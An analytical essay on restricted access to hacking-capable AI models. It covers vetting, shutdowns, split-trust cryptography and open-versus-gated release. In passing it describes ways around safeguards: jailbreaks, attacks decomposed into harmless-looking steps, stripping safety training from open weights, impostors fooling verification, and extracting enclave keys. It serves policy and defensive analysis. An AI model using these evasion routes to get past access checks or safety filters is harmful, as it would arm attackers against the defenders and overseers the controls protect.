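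Wired identified the company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile network. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that Anthropic removed it as soon as the White House asked, days before the order. SK Telecom denies having ties to China. It earned only about $1.9 million there in 2024 and had seven employees in the country, although its parent group has large Chinese interests. SK hynix, a chipmaker in the same group, got Mythos at the same time. Either Anthropic approved a customer it should have refused, or the White House forced out one that had done nothing wrong. The public evidence doesn't show which. If the officials' account is right, doubts about one of roughly 200 customers contributed to all the others losing access to the newest model.

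The staff and systems that approve users and withdraw access can cause harm even if no one steals a password. An employee with enough authority could sell an approval or cut off a customer out of spite. An outsider could exploit the provider's readiness to suspend accounts. For example, an attacker might break into a hospital's AI account and openly violate the rules to get it suspended, then attack the hospital with ransomware while its security team is without access to the AI.

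Persistence helps an attacker too. Anthropic lets a rejected applicant try again after seven days. If a spy agency's front company had a 5% chance of fooling the reviewers each time, and the attempts were independent, 52 attempts in a year would give it a 93% chance of getting in. One company's attempts wouldn't be independent, because reviewers can look up its earlier applications, but attempts spread across dozens of front companies would be closer to independent.

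Anthropic and OpenAI also use the same company, Persona, to verify individuals' identities. Anthropic states this in its own instructions, and Biometric Update reports it for OpenAI. Persona, not Anthropic, holds the identity documents and selfies of Anthropic's applicants. Someone who took control of Persona's systems might steal documents belonging to both companies' applicants, approve impostors or reject honest people.

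An impostor would still have to get past the AI companies' own checks. OpenAI makes its own decision about access and considers signs such as the health of the applicant's device. Anthropic's upper tiers ask for proof of offensive security work, but an impostor could use some evidence that belongs to a real testing firm, such as its listing in a public registry, which doesn't prove that the applicant works there. Anthropic also asks organisations to apply from an address on their own email domain, so the impostor would need a mailbox at the firm. For the lowest tier, an individual needs mainly an ID and a description of their work, so a false result from Persona would bring an impostor much closer to getting access.

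Honest users can pass the supplier's identity check and still be refused by the provider. *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a user who had held trusted access since April and had to move to a new account before a deadline. Persona's check succeeded, but OpenAI's site kept showing messages that it couldn't verify the user's identity or that the account was ineligible. This is one complaint and the cause may have been trivial, but a fault that rejected everyone would look the same to each user.

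The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access, Anthropic's highest tier, which makes it harder for one bribed employee to approve a fraudulent applicant. The government's role also gives it a say over who may test the systems that matter most, and a foreign power company may not welcome American officials reviewing its application. The reviews have no target completion time. Anthropic describes the arrangement as collaboration, but after June a company would be taking a risk if it approved an applicant over the government's objection.

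### The power to choose defenders

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) stated the complaint about private power most directly. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. Now they also compete on access to models, and two AI companies decide who gets it. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. A small security company without access could lose customers to a rival that had it, even if the small company's staff were better.

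Anthropic's commercial interests make its role as gatekeeper harder to accept. Samsung and SK hynix both invested in Anthropic and both received Mythos in June. As two of the world's largest chipmakers, they were sensible choices anyway, but a rejected competitor can't tell whether the investment helped. Anthropic also sells its own scanning product, Claude Security. Security firms need Anthropic's separate approval for each product that uses privileged access, so Anthropic decides whether to approve products that compete with its own. It isn't yet accepting applications for products that let customers prompt the model, though this rule is even-handed, since Claude Security doesn't let customers prompt Mythos either.

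The companies answer that their programmes reach far more defenders than a complete ban would. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that releasing a filtered model widely and a more permissive one to vetted users would let more organisations, such as local water utilities, use advanced tools. Government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*. Anthropic now publishes what evidence it wants from applicants, and those it turns down can still use its ordinary models.

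Published rules are better than two months of lobbying, but the company that wrote them also judges the second application and withdraws access at its "sole discretion". In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic asked that any government power to block a model follow a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A defender whose account Anthropic has closed could reasonably ask for the same kind of process.

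### The case for an off switch

The shutdown that alarmed defenders also showed the main advantage of a gatekeeper, which is that it can withdraw a model quickly. Anthropic withdrew a model it had released to hundreds of millions of people, with about 90 minutes' notice according to TechSpot. That speed would have been valuable if criminals had been using a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 to attack hospitals. Nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, such as GLM-5.3.

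A gatekeeper can also fix a model and return it to service. During the June shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

The switch works best when the person using it can tell a serious problem from a small one. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily it can be turned into an attack and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first measure if Anthropic's tests were right. With an agreed scale, the government might have asked in June for a new filter instead of a licence.

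It also helps if a developer can cut off only some users. An analysis published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the order was probably not aimed at Europe. Export control was the only legal tool immediately available, and it happens to work by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers to consider whether they need ways to check where their users are from. Anthropic's cyber programme already asks individuals for photo ID, although a driving licence often doesn't show nationality. Better checks would let Americans keep access under a similar order. They would also make such an order easier for the government to issue, since most of the people who lost access would be foreigners.

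### When a second provider helps

Adding providers raises the risk of theft, because a thief needs to get into only one. It also lowers the risk that a defender with accounts at several providers loses all access, because all of them would have to shut down. Suppose each provider has a 5% chance per year of a serious theft and a 5% chance of a long shutdown, and thefts at different providers are independent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much the risk of losing all access depends on what causes the shutdowns.

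| Providers | Chance of at least one serious theft | Chance that all are shut down, if causes are separate | Chance that all are shut down, if most causes are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 0.25% | 4% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.01% | 4% |

In the last column, there is a 4% chance that one event stops every provider, and about a 1% chance that each provider stops independently. Adding a second provider then nearly doubles the risk of theft but barely reduces the risk of losing access. A technical fault or a dishonest employee at one company belongs in the column for separate causes. A US government order belongs in the last column, because the government restricted both Anthropic and OpenAI in the same summer. A failure at Persona could also affect both companies, though mainly people who were applying or verifying again.

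French leaders responded to the June order by calling for more support for Mistral, a French AI company. A strong European provider would be much less exposed to American orders than a third American one. But it would help only if its models were good enough to replace Mythos, and attackers would then have reason to steal its accounts too.

Defenders also have to arrange a backup before they need it. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks but has been running late. At that pace, a team that applied for a replacement on the first day of an 18-day shutdown would get it just as the original came back. A spare account avoids the wait, but it is one more account to protect, and its owner may be slow to notice strange activity because hardly anyone uses it.

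No provider can switch off a downloaded open-weight model, and a thief gains nothing by stealing a file that anyone can download. Such a model will be some months behind the restricted ones, and some organisations can't use Chinese models, but for many security teams it would be the cheapest way to prepare for another shutdown.

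## Splitting trust among several holders

A defender who opens an account with a second AI provider gives thieves a second place to break into, and one break-in is still enough. Under split trust, no single person or organisation can use a power alone, so a thief has to compromise several of them. Clipper's designers divided each key between two agencies, which didn't satisfy the critics of escrow. But cryptographers have better ways to divide a key, and some institutions have used split control for decades. How much split trust can help with AI depends on which powers a company can divide.

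### Secret sharing

Cutting a secret into pieces is the obvious way to divide it, but it makes the secret easier for each holder to guess and easier to lose. Suppose one person remembers the first three digits of a safe's six-digit combination and a colleague remembers the last three. Each of them then has only 1,000 combinations left to try instead of a million, and if either forgets, they will have trouble opening the safe.

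Padlocks avoid the guessing, but the number of locks and keys soon becomes impractical. In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) describes a puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

Shamir's own method relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line but one point doesn't. Suppose a company wants any two of its three directors to be able to recover the secret number 7:

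1. It picks a line that has the value 7 at *x* = 0 and a random slope, say 3, so *f(x)* = 7 + 3*x*.
2. It works out the line's value at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. (Mathematicians call this working modulo 11.) The values 10, 13 and 16 become 10, 2 and 5.
3. It gives one of these shares to each director and destroys its own record of the line.

The first and third directors can now recover the secret. Between *x* = 1 and *x* = 3 the value goes from 10 to 5, a change of −5, which is the same as 6 modulo 11. A change of 6 over two steps gives a slope of 3. The secret is the value at *x* = 0, one step back from the first director's 10, so it is 10 − 3 = 7.

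One director alone learns nothing about the secret. The first director knows that the line passes through 10 at *x* = 1, but each possible secret from 0 to 10 has a line that fits that point. If the secret were 4, for example, the slope would be 6. Because the company chose the slope at random, all eleven secrets are equally likely, and no amount of computing power would help. Real systems replace 11 with a prime number so large that guessing is hopeless. To require three holders instead of two, the company would use a parabola. In general, a threshold of *t* holders needs a curve of degree *t* − 1.

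The company can also replace the shares without changing the secret, by drawing a new line through 7. With a slope of 8, the shares become 4, 1 and 9. A thief who had stolen the first director's old share, 10, and later got the second director's new one, 1, would calculate 8 instead of 7. This helps against patient intruders such as Salt Typhoon, who might otherwise collect shares one at a time over several years, but it works only if the directors destroy their old shares.

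Shamir suggested giving more important people more shares. In a scheme that requires three shares, a company's president might hold three and could then act alone. This is convenient, but it makes the president a single point of failure again.

### Signing without assembling the key

Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Any three executives put their cards into a machine, which assembles the key, signs the cheque and then destroys the key. A dishonest executive would need two accomplices. The machine stores no secrets between uses, so people can be allowed to inspect it, but somebody could alter it to keep a copy of the key.

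A threshold signature lets holders sign without assembling the whole key. Each holder uses a share to compute part of the signature, and anyone can combine the parts. The example of the three directors shows roughly how this works. The secret is twice the first director's share minus the second's: 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. Suppose "signing" the message 4 means multiplying it by the secret, which gives 28, or 6 modulo 11. The first director computes 2 × 10 × 4, which is 3 modulo 11. The second computes −2 × 4, which is also 3 modulo 11. The two parts add up to 6, the correct signature, and neither director has seen the other's share.

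Multiplication would be useless in practice, because anyone could recover the secret by dividing the signature by 4. Real schemes use operations that nobody knows how to reverse at realistic sizes. A dishonest holder could also spoil the result by sending a wrong part, so good schemes include a way to check each part.

*NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invites cryptographers to submit designs for signing, encrypting, decrypting and generating keys in this way. The outputs have to be interchangeable with ordinary ones, so a phone could check a software update in the usual way however many people signed it. If the holders create their shares together, the whole key never has to exist anywhere, which would have mattered for Clipper, whose keys began on a workstation. NIST held a third round of preview talks on possible submissions in September and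 October 2026, so it is still collecting designs and has not chosen any.

### Micali's fair escrow

Shamir's scheme assumes that whoever hands out the shares is honest. A company backing up its own key has every reason to be, but a criminal who has to deposit a key with the government could give the trustees random numbers, and nobody would notice until the police tried to use them.

Micali (1993), in *Fair Public-Key Cryptosystems*, found a way to check. Users would choose their own keys and divide them among five trustees, such as federal judges, and each trustee could confirm that a piece was genuine without seeing the others. The simplest version works with Diffie–Hellman keys. In that system the private key is a secret number, and the public key is a fixed base raised to that power, modulo a large prime. Here it is with three trustees, a base of 2 and the prime 11:

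1. The user picks three private pieces, 2, 3 and 4. Their sum, 9, is the private key.
2. The user raises 2 to the power of each piece, which gives 4, 8 and 16, or 4, 8 and 5 modulo 11. These are the public pieces.
3. Each trustee receives one private piece, raises 2 to that power and checks that the answer matches the public piece.
4. A registration centre multiplies the public pieces. It gets 4 × 8 × 5 = 160, which is 6 modulo 11, and checks that this equals the user's public key. It does, since 2⁹ = 512 is also 6 modulo 11.

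Multiplying powers of the same base adds the exponents, so if both checks pass, the private pieces must add up to the right key. With five trustees, any four together learn nothing useful. Micali also described a version in which any three of the five can rebuild the key. The user makes a separate set of pieces for each of the ten groups of three, so each trustee holds six pieces. Kilian and Leighton (1994) wrote that the US government had bought a licence to the technology.

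Micali thought Clipper's design was flawed, because a chip factory that receives both agencies' numbers "single-handedly knows" the chip's secret. It would be safer for one agency to put its number into the chip and ship the chip to the other. Fair escrow was flawed too, because a key the police had rebuilt would keep working after their court order expired. Micali suggested that users have a different key for each month, so that an order for March would open only March's messages.

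Trustees might also warn a suspect. Micali proposed disguising each request so that the trustees couldn't tell whose key they were releasing. This prevents warnings but weakens the safeguard. A trustee who doesn't know the target can check only that the paperwork looks valid, so five trustees shown the same forged court order would probably all approve it.

### How much splitting helps

Suppose that an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each of five holders in a given year, and that these chances are independent. In a 3-of-5 scheme the attacker needs at least three of them. The probability is

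10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

The terms cover the cases where exactly three, exactly four and all five holders fail. A single holder would fail 5% of the time, so splitting trust cuts the risk by a factor of about 43.

A 1% yearly chance of a common-cause failure, such as a flaw in login software that all five holders use, would raise the total risk to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012, or about 1.1%. Almost all the remaining risk would then come from the common cause.

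Holders can also be unavailable when someone needs them. In the last column of this table, each holder is assumed to be unavailable 10% of the time, again independently. All of these rates are invented.

| Holders needed | Attacker gets enough holders | The same, with a 1% common cause | Too few holders within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 6.0% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
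| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 27% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 1.0% | 41% |

If the holders are independent, requiring all five makes theft almost impossible. If they share a common cause of failure, requiring all five is hardly any safer than requiring three, and the holders can't act 41% of the time. Adding people doesn't help much either, because a 5-of-9 scheme with the same common cause still fails 1.0% of the time. A low threshold can even be worse than having no scheme, because an attacker who needs only two of nine holders succeeds 7.1% of the time even without a common cause. Beyond about five holders, it makes more sense to spend money on giving them separate employers, login systems and suppliers than on adding more holders.

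Micali called the corruption of all five judges "absolutely remote". That is right if somebody has to bribe them one at a time, but less convincing if the same court administrators look after the computers where all five keep their pieces.

Thieves have exploited weaknesses shared by key holders in cryptocurrency, where many companies require several signatures to move money. In 2022 North Korean hackers stole around $600 million from the Ronin network, which needed five of nine keys to approve a withdrawal. One company, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine and could sign with a fifth under an old permission that nobody had cancelled. In February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI again blamed North Korea. This time the signers were separate people with separate keys, but they all used the same web software to see what they were signing. The hackers altered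 that software so that the theft looked like a routine transfer, and the signers approved it.

### When a holder goes missing

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for cryptographers, divided the key to its 2025 election among three trustees. It required all three to decrypt the result so that no two could collude to read people's votes. According to *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, one trustee, Moti Yung, permanently lost his part, and the IACR had to annul the election because nobody could determine who had won. Yung resigned as a trustee, and the association decided to require only two of three in future, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results*.

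If each trustee has a 1% chance of losing a key, a 3-of-3 scheme fails about 3% of the time and a 2-of-3 scheme about 0.03%. In exchange, the IACR has to accept that collusion now takes only two trustees. Shamir warned in 1979 that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group, and recommended having 2*t* − 1 holders for a threshold of *t*, so that the scheme survives the loss of nearly half its shares.

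### The internet's root key

The internet's naming system turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Since 2010 a cryptographic key at the top of the system has let computers check that the addresses they receive are genuine. ICANN, the organisation that looks after the key, uses it about four times a year in a public ceremony at one of two guarded sites, in California and Virginia.

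ICANN keeps the key inside a tamper-resistant machine in a safe. The smart cards that switch the machine on are in locked boxes in a second safe. Each site has seven volunteers from the internet community, who each hold the key to one box, and at least three have to take part. ICANN's staff open the safes, and no employee can open both. The group then signs the working keys that Verisign, a separate company, will use for everyday signing over the next three months. Anyone can watch online. Restoring a backup takes five of seven other volunteers, who each hold part of what is needed.

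This threshold scheme divides permission to use the key, but the whole key is stored in the machine. A thief who stole the machine and defeated its tamper protection wouldn't need any cards.

The known problems with the root key have involved availability, not theft. In February 2020 the lock on one of the safes failed, and ICANN postponed a ceremony for several days while locksmiths drilled it open. Two months later the pandemic kept volunteers from travelling, so some of them sent their box keys to ICANN. Its staff carried out the ceremony while the volunteers watched by video, and signed enough material for nine months instead of three. This was a sensible way to keep the system running, but it gave ICANN's employees everything they needed to use the key during that ceremony, and the main protection against misuse was that people were watching.

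The ceremony suits a key that ICANN uses a few times a year on dates it picks. Software signing keys had the same advantage of infrequent, planned use over the unlocking key in Ray Ozzie's proposal. The ceremony would be unworkable for a decision that somebody has to make every few minutes.

### Two-person control of nuclear weapons

The US armed forces do not let anyone be alone with a nuclear weapon. To launch a Minuteman missile, two officers in an underground control centre have to turn their switches at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Officers in a second centre normally have to do the same, and officers in the squadron's other centres can try to block a launch they think is unauthorised.

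This arrangement is built to work within minutes, unlike the root key ceremony. Split control can be fast if the holders are always on duty. But that is expensive, because staffing two positions around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or about nine full-time employees.

There has been no known unauthorised launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon, but the checks on these weapons have failed together at least once. In August 2007, airmen in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a bomber without realising that they carried nuclear warheads, and the crew flew them to Louisiana. Several teams should have inspected the missiles, but they skipped the check or assumed that somebody else had done it, and the warheads went unnoticed for about 36 hours. Adding checkers can make each of them less careful, so their checks can still fail together, and cryptography can't prevent that.

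The two-person rule also covers only part of the process. A US president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement, and the officers check that the order is genuine but don't judge whether it is wise.

### What an AI company can divide

| Power | Who could share it | What a thief could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a user or raising a tier | Reviewers in two organisations | Fool both with the same forged evidence |
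| Copying or moving the weights | Engineers in separate teams | Attack the servers where the model runs |
| Authorising a dangerous task | The user and a colleague | Break the task into harmless-looking steps |
| Reading stored prompts | The provider and the customer | Read new prompts as they arrive |
| Receiving the model's answer | Nobody | Take it from the user's machine |

#### Approving users

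Approval is the easiest of these to divide, because nobody needs it within minutes. Anthropic's target times of days or weeks leave room for a second reviewer. If an impostor has a 5% chance of fooling each reviewer, the chance of fooling both is 0.25%, but only if the reviewers are independent, which they are not if both read the same forged certificate. It would be better for the second reviewer to check something else, for instance by phoning the security firm on a number from a public register. Approval for Specialized Access is already divided, since the US government takes part in the review.

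Withdrawing access should take fewer people than granting it. A sensible rule might let one person on duty suspend an account for 24 hours but require two people to extend the suspension. The two-person requirement would limit the harm a spiteful employee could do. It would help less if ransomware attackers tricked the provider into suspending a hospital's account, since 24 hours might be long enough for their attack.

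#### Moving the weights

A company rarely needs to copy a model's weights to a new place, so it could require something close to a key ceremony each time. It could encrypt the stored file and divide the key among five people in different teams. But the servers that answer customers need the weights in usable form all day, so a thief who breaks into one of them could steal the weights without the five people's help. The machine that holds the root key has the same weakness, but ICANN can lock it in a safe between ceremonies.

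Several companies could in principle each hold a share of the weights and compute the model's answers together, much as the directors computed a signature, but this is very slow. PUMA, a system that Ye Dong and colleagues published in 2023, took about five minutes to produce one token with a seven-billion-parameter model, which is tiny by current standards. Even at a hundred times that speed, generating a 5,000-token exploit would take over four hours.

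#### Authorising a task

A provider could require a customer's engineer to get approval from a colleague with a separate hardware key before the model attacks a live system. A thief with one stolen account then couldn't order such an attack. But if a team of 75 makes 20 such requests each per day, and each approval takes two minutes, the team will spend 50 hours a day on approvals, and people will soon start clicking "approve" without reading. So the rule works for rare and clearly dangerous actions, such as a test on a working power grid. It wouldn't have stopped the Chinese hackers of 2025, who divided their attacks into steps that looked harmless.

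#### Holding the logs

A provider could encrypt the prompts it retains so that reading them requires both its own share of a key and the customer's. An intruder at only one of the two organisations then could not read the archive. However, software that looks for misuse across 30 days of prompts has to read them, so it would also need the full key or would have to run before encryption. It would be simpler to store a hash of each day's log with a second organisation. The hash would reveal whether a thief with an administrator's account had altered or deleted the log, though it would not stop the thief from reading it.

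#### The session

No matter how many people approve a request, the answer appears in readable form on one user's machine, where malicious software can copy it. The only remedy is for the provider to return less information, as Anthropic's scanning product Claude Security does. That doesn't work for a penetration tester who needs a working exploit, because the provider would have to withhold the exploit itself.

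### What AI companies do now

In 2024, OpenAI described an internal system that can require several people to approve an employee's access to sensitive resources such as model weights. Anthropic said in May 2025 that two people had to authorise access to model weights.

A rule that two people must approve an action depends on the security of the software that counts the approvals. Storm-0558's stolen key let it pose as any user of Microsoft's email service. An attacker with similar control over an AI company's login system could pose as every approver at once, so requiring five approvals instead of two would not help. Splitting a key into shares stored on five separate pieces of hardware would protect against this attack, because logging in as the holders doesn't produce the shares. This is worth the extra work for the few most important powers, above all moving the weights and changing the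 approval rules.

Stelling and colleagues found that AI companies' published safety frameworks mostly leave unclear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. On the same frameworks, seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75%. If a chief executive can overrule every approver, the company has the same problem that the president poses in the nuclear example, and its approval rules protect against everyone except the chief executive.

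Confidential computing is the main technical proposal for protecting weights while a model is running. In June 2025 Anthropic and Pattern Labs, the security firm now called Irregular, published work on using it to serve AI models. It goes roughly like this:

1. The processor encrypts the memory it is using, so that administrators of the machine see only scrambled data.
2. It measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key built into the chip. This is called attestation.
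3. A separate service checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved software.
4. If they match, the service releases the key that decrypts the weights, but only to that processor.

Trust can be split at the third step. If several people have to sign each addition to the approved list, one bribed engineer can't load a program that copies the weights out. But the approved software can still have flaws, and a thief with a stolen account would use it as the real customer does.

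The chips are another common cause of failure. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from protected systems on recent Intel and AMD processors using equipment that cost under $1,000. An attacker with such keys can forge an attestation, and the service then releases the weights to an unprotected machine. The attack requires physical access to a server, so most criminals couldn't carry it out, but a data centre technician could.

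In 2025, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed attaching a tamper-resistant guard processor to AI chips to check what the chips are doing and enforce agreed rules. If changing those rules required signatures from several organisations, no single company or government could loosen them. The system would not stop a thief from running stolen weights on chips without the guard processor, and millions of those already exist.

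### Why splitting did not rescue Clipper

When US officials revived the idea of split keys, Techdirt's *White House Floats Idea Of Crypto Backdoor* (2015) argued that government agencies had worked together to abuse surveillance before, and that a back door weakens a system whether or not its key is split. Abelson and colleagues had made a more careful version of this argument in 1998. They accepted that splitting the key lowers the risk of theft, but warned that the whole key, once assembled for the police, would be a new weak point.

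Threshold decryption can now largely remove that weak point, because it lets the holders decrypt a call without ever assembling the key. The decrypted call would still end up on one investigator's computer, just as an exploit ends up on one tester's laptop. Two agencies that answer to the same president are also not very independent of each other. An AI company that splits approval between two of its own employees has the same weakness, though it could bring in an outside organisation more easily than the US government could have shared its wiretaps with one.

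The demand for speed made escrowed keys awkward to split, but it is less of a problem for AI. A company can take days to approve a customer and can make people wait to copy the weights. Customers expect answers in seconds only during a session, which nobody can split among several holders anyway.

Splitting Clipper's keys reduced a new danger, but people could avoid that danger altogether by using encryption without escrow. An AI company would still have its weights if it closed its privileged tiers, so splitting control of the weights reduces a risk that exists anyway. The critics' reply still partly applies to the privileged accounts, since a company could decide not to issue them, and a second approver doesn't protect against malicious software on an approved user's laptop.

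## Few accounts or many: restricted release against the alternatives

A company that considers its privileged accounts too dangerous can stop issuing them. Whether it should do so depends on premise 5, that no feasible alternative carries less total risk. The developer of a model that is very good at hacking has roughly five choices:

| Policy | Who can use the dangerous abilities | What a thief could steal | Main cost |
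|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone | Nothing that isn't already free | Nobody can withdraw the model |
| Public access with filters | The company's staff, and anyone with a jailbreak | Staff accounts, the weights | Filters block defenders too |
| Broad verified access | Thousands of vetted users | Any of thousands of accounts, the weights | Many accounts to protect |
| Narrow vetted access | A few chosen organisations | A smaller number of accounts, the weights | Most defenders go without |
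| Use only inside the company | The company's staff | Staff accounts, the weights | All outside defenders go without |

Companies mix these policies, as Anthropic does with its filtered public models and its three tiers.

### Open weights

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), who all have ties to security companies, argue in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that defenders can't safely let a few AI companies decide what a model costs, who can use it and whether it can be audited. A bank that isn't allowed to send its source code to outsiders can run an open-weight model on its own machines. The paper doesn't claim that open models match the best restricted ones. Its authors expect defenders to use open models mainly for parts of the job, such as a first pass over the code or a draft of a fix.

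A free model can still be expensive, because somebody has to check what it finds. Pesoli and colleagues calculate the cost like this:

*cost per confirmed flaw = (cost of producing reports + cost of checking them) ÷ (number of reports × share that are real)*

Suppose an open model produces 1,000 reports of flaws at $1 each and 5% are real, while a restricted model produces 1,000 at $20 each and 40% are real. If checking a report takes two hours at $100 an hour, each confirmed flaw costs $4,020 with the open model and $550 with the restricted one. These figures are invented, but they show why a defender might want a privileged account even when an open model is available.

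The case against publishing the strongest models is that the developer can never take them back. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) add that safety tests on the original model reveal little about modified copies. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200.

Publishing a model that is no better than GLM-5.3 would add little danger, because attackers already have GLM-5.3. Publishing one that is months ahead would permanently give every attacker the access that a thief gets from a stolen account only until the provider closes it. This could be less risky than restricting the model only if defenders gained much more from it than attackers did, and neither paper measures this.

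### Filters for everyone

A company could offer only the filtered public model and have no trusted customers. Thieves would have no privileged customer accounts to steal, and the provider could repair its filters when someone found a jailbreak. Anthropic wrote in June that it wanted to make Mythos-level abilities generally available once it had strong enough safeguards.

But the filters would also block legitimate testers, and neither big company has been willing to rely on filters alone. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first.

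### What narrow access achieved

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the best evidence for narrow access. It compares 13 large American members of Project Glasswing with Chinese technology firms that Anthropic's terms exclude. The study measures how much each group's published flaws changed after the launch and takes the difference, so anything that affected both groups equally, such as better AI models in general, should cancel out.

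Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm per month. They disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws and took no longer than before to fix the flaws people reported.

Disclosing a flaw also tells attackers about it, so the extra disclosures could have backfired. Mosk found no sign that they did. The share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4% before the launch. However, both before and after the launch, the firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The share fell because the total number of disclosed flaws grew. Attackers apparently weren't using the extra flaws, which is good news, but it doesn't show that attacks on these firms became rarer. The data can rule out a doubling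 of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Anthropic chose the members, China has different disclosure rules, and Mosk could see when firms released fixes but not whether customers installed them. More importantly for premise 5, the study compares firms that had the model with firms that didn't, so it doesn't show whether giving accounts to 5,000 organisations would have been better or worse than giving them to 50. The large benefit to members is also the best available measure of the benefit that everyone else missed by not having the model.

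### The defenders who are left out

In *The Glasswing Warning* (May 2026), Rakesh Shah wrote that companies outside Project Glasswing were on their own. Shah is a vice-president at Quest Software, which sells security products to such companies. His claim is too strong, because when a project member fixes a flaw in Windows or a browser, everyone who installs the update benefits.

But attackers can study the fix too, as Ament and colleagues did with Firefox. Shah warns that attackers can produce a working attack within days, before a typical company has updated most of its computers. A company that updates slowly could be worse off for a while because a Glasswing member found a flaw. Mosk's results suggest this wasn't common in the first few months, although public exploit code for the members' products increased by about two thirds, roughly as much as the number of disclosed flaws did.

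Some of the benefit also reached other software through people who never had the model. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with flaws published in 2024. Those who had worked only on Glasswing members' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. They seem to have moved to code where they didn't have to compete with Mythos. The fall may have begun before the launch, so the model probably doesn't explain all of it.

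Foreign governments have a different complaint. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that allied defenders need to have, and independently control, the same abilities that are dangerous enough to restrict. It proposes that AI companies set up priority access schemes for national cyber agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and the teams that respond to break-ins. An account would give these defenders access but not control, since the company or its government could still withdraw it.

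OpenAI has argued for giving many more people access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that in the spring the company planned to give trusted access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, when only about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, said nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. But OpenAI initially limited its own most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

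Pesoli and colleagues also prefer verified access over a small closed circle, partly because outsiders can't check what a closed circle achieves. Outsiders can't see how many of the model's reports are false alarms, or whether the model reduces total security work or just passes it to somebody else.

More accounts would not help every defender. Volunteers who maintain open-source software already struggle to check the reports they receive, and a thousand new users with Mythos would send them more. Pesoli and colleagues think that whoever finds a flaw should confirm it and write a fix before contacting the maintainer, and that programmes should measure accepted fixes per hour of the maintainer's time.

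Defenders like these may need finished work more than a model. A small water company, for example, might be able to install a patch but unable to protect a privileged account. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security and said Mythos 5 would soon be available inside other companies' defensive tools. In October, it launched a programme that sends engineers as well as models to the operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks.

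### Matching access to the danger

A framework from 2025 called differential access tries to favour defenders without choosing one policy for every model. It has three approaches:

- **Promote access.** For abilities that carry little risk, the developer publishes the model or actively helps defenders to adopt it.
- **Manage access.** For riskier abilities, it vets users and gives the more trusted ones more.
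- **Deny by default.** For the most dangerous abilities, such as those that would give a small gang the skills of a government, it admits only a handful of defenders.

The developer rates its model in each area of hacking from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state) and uses the highest rating. It then considers how well each defender could use and protect access to the model, and how many other people depend on that defender.

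According to the framework, each approach has drawbacks. Promoting access also equips criminals, with little oversight of what they do. Managed access involves a lot of administration and perhaps new technical controls, which slow legitimate users. Badly designed tiers could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders and even lead to lawsuits. Denying access by default leaves out schools, clinics and water utilities, which are already frequent targets. If a hostile government then builds or steals a similar model, most defenders will be unprepared for it.

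They also concede that the few defenders with access will become valuable targets, much as cryptographers said of escrow agents. One of their schemes avoids this by giving clients no access to the model. A government or another operator would run the model and carry out simulated attacks on the clients' systems as a service.

Toh and Jain propose three tiers for all kinds of AI:

| Tier | Intended users | Conditions |
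|---|---|---|
| 1. AI for Learning | Students, teachers, the public | Deliberately limited models that anyone may download, even anonymously |
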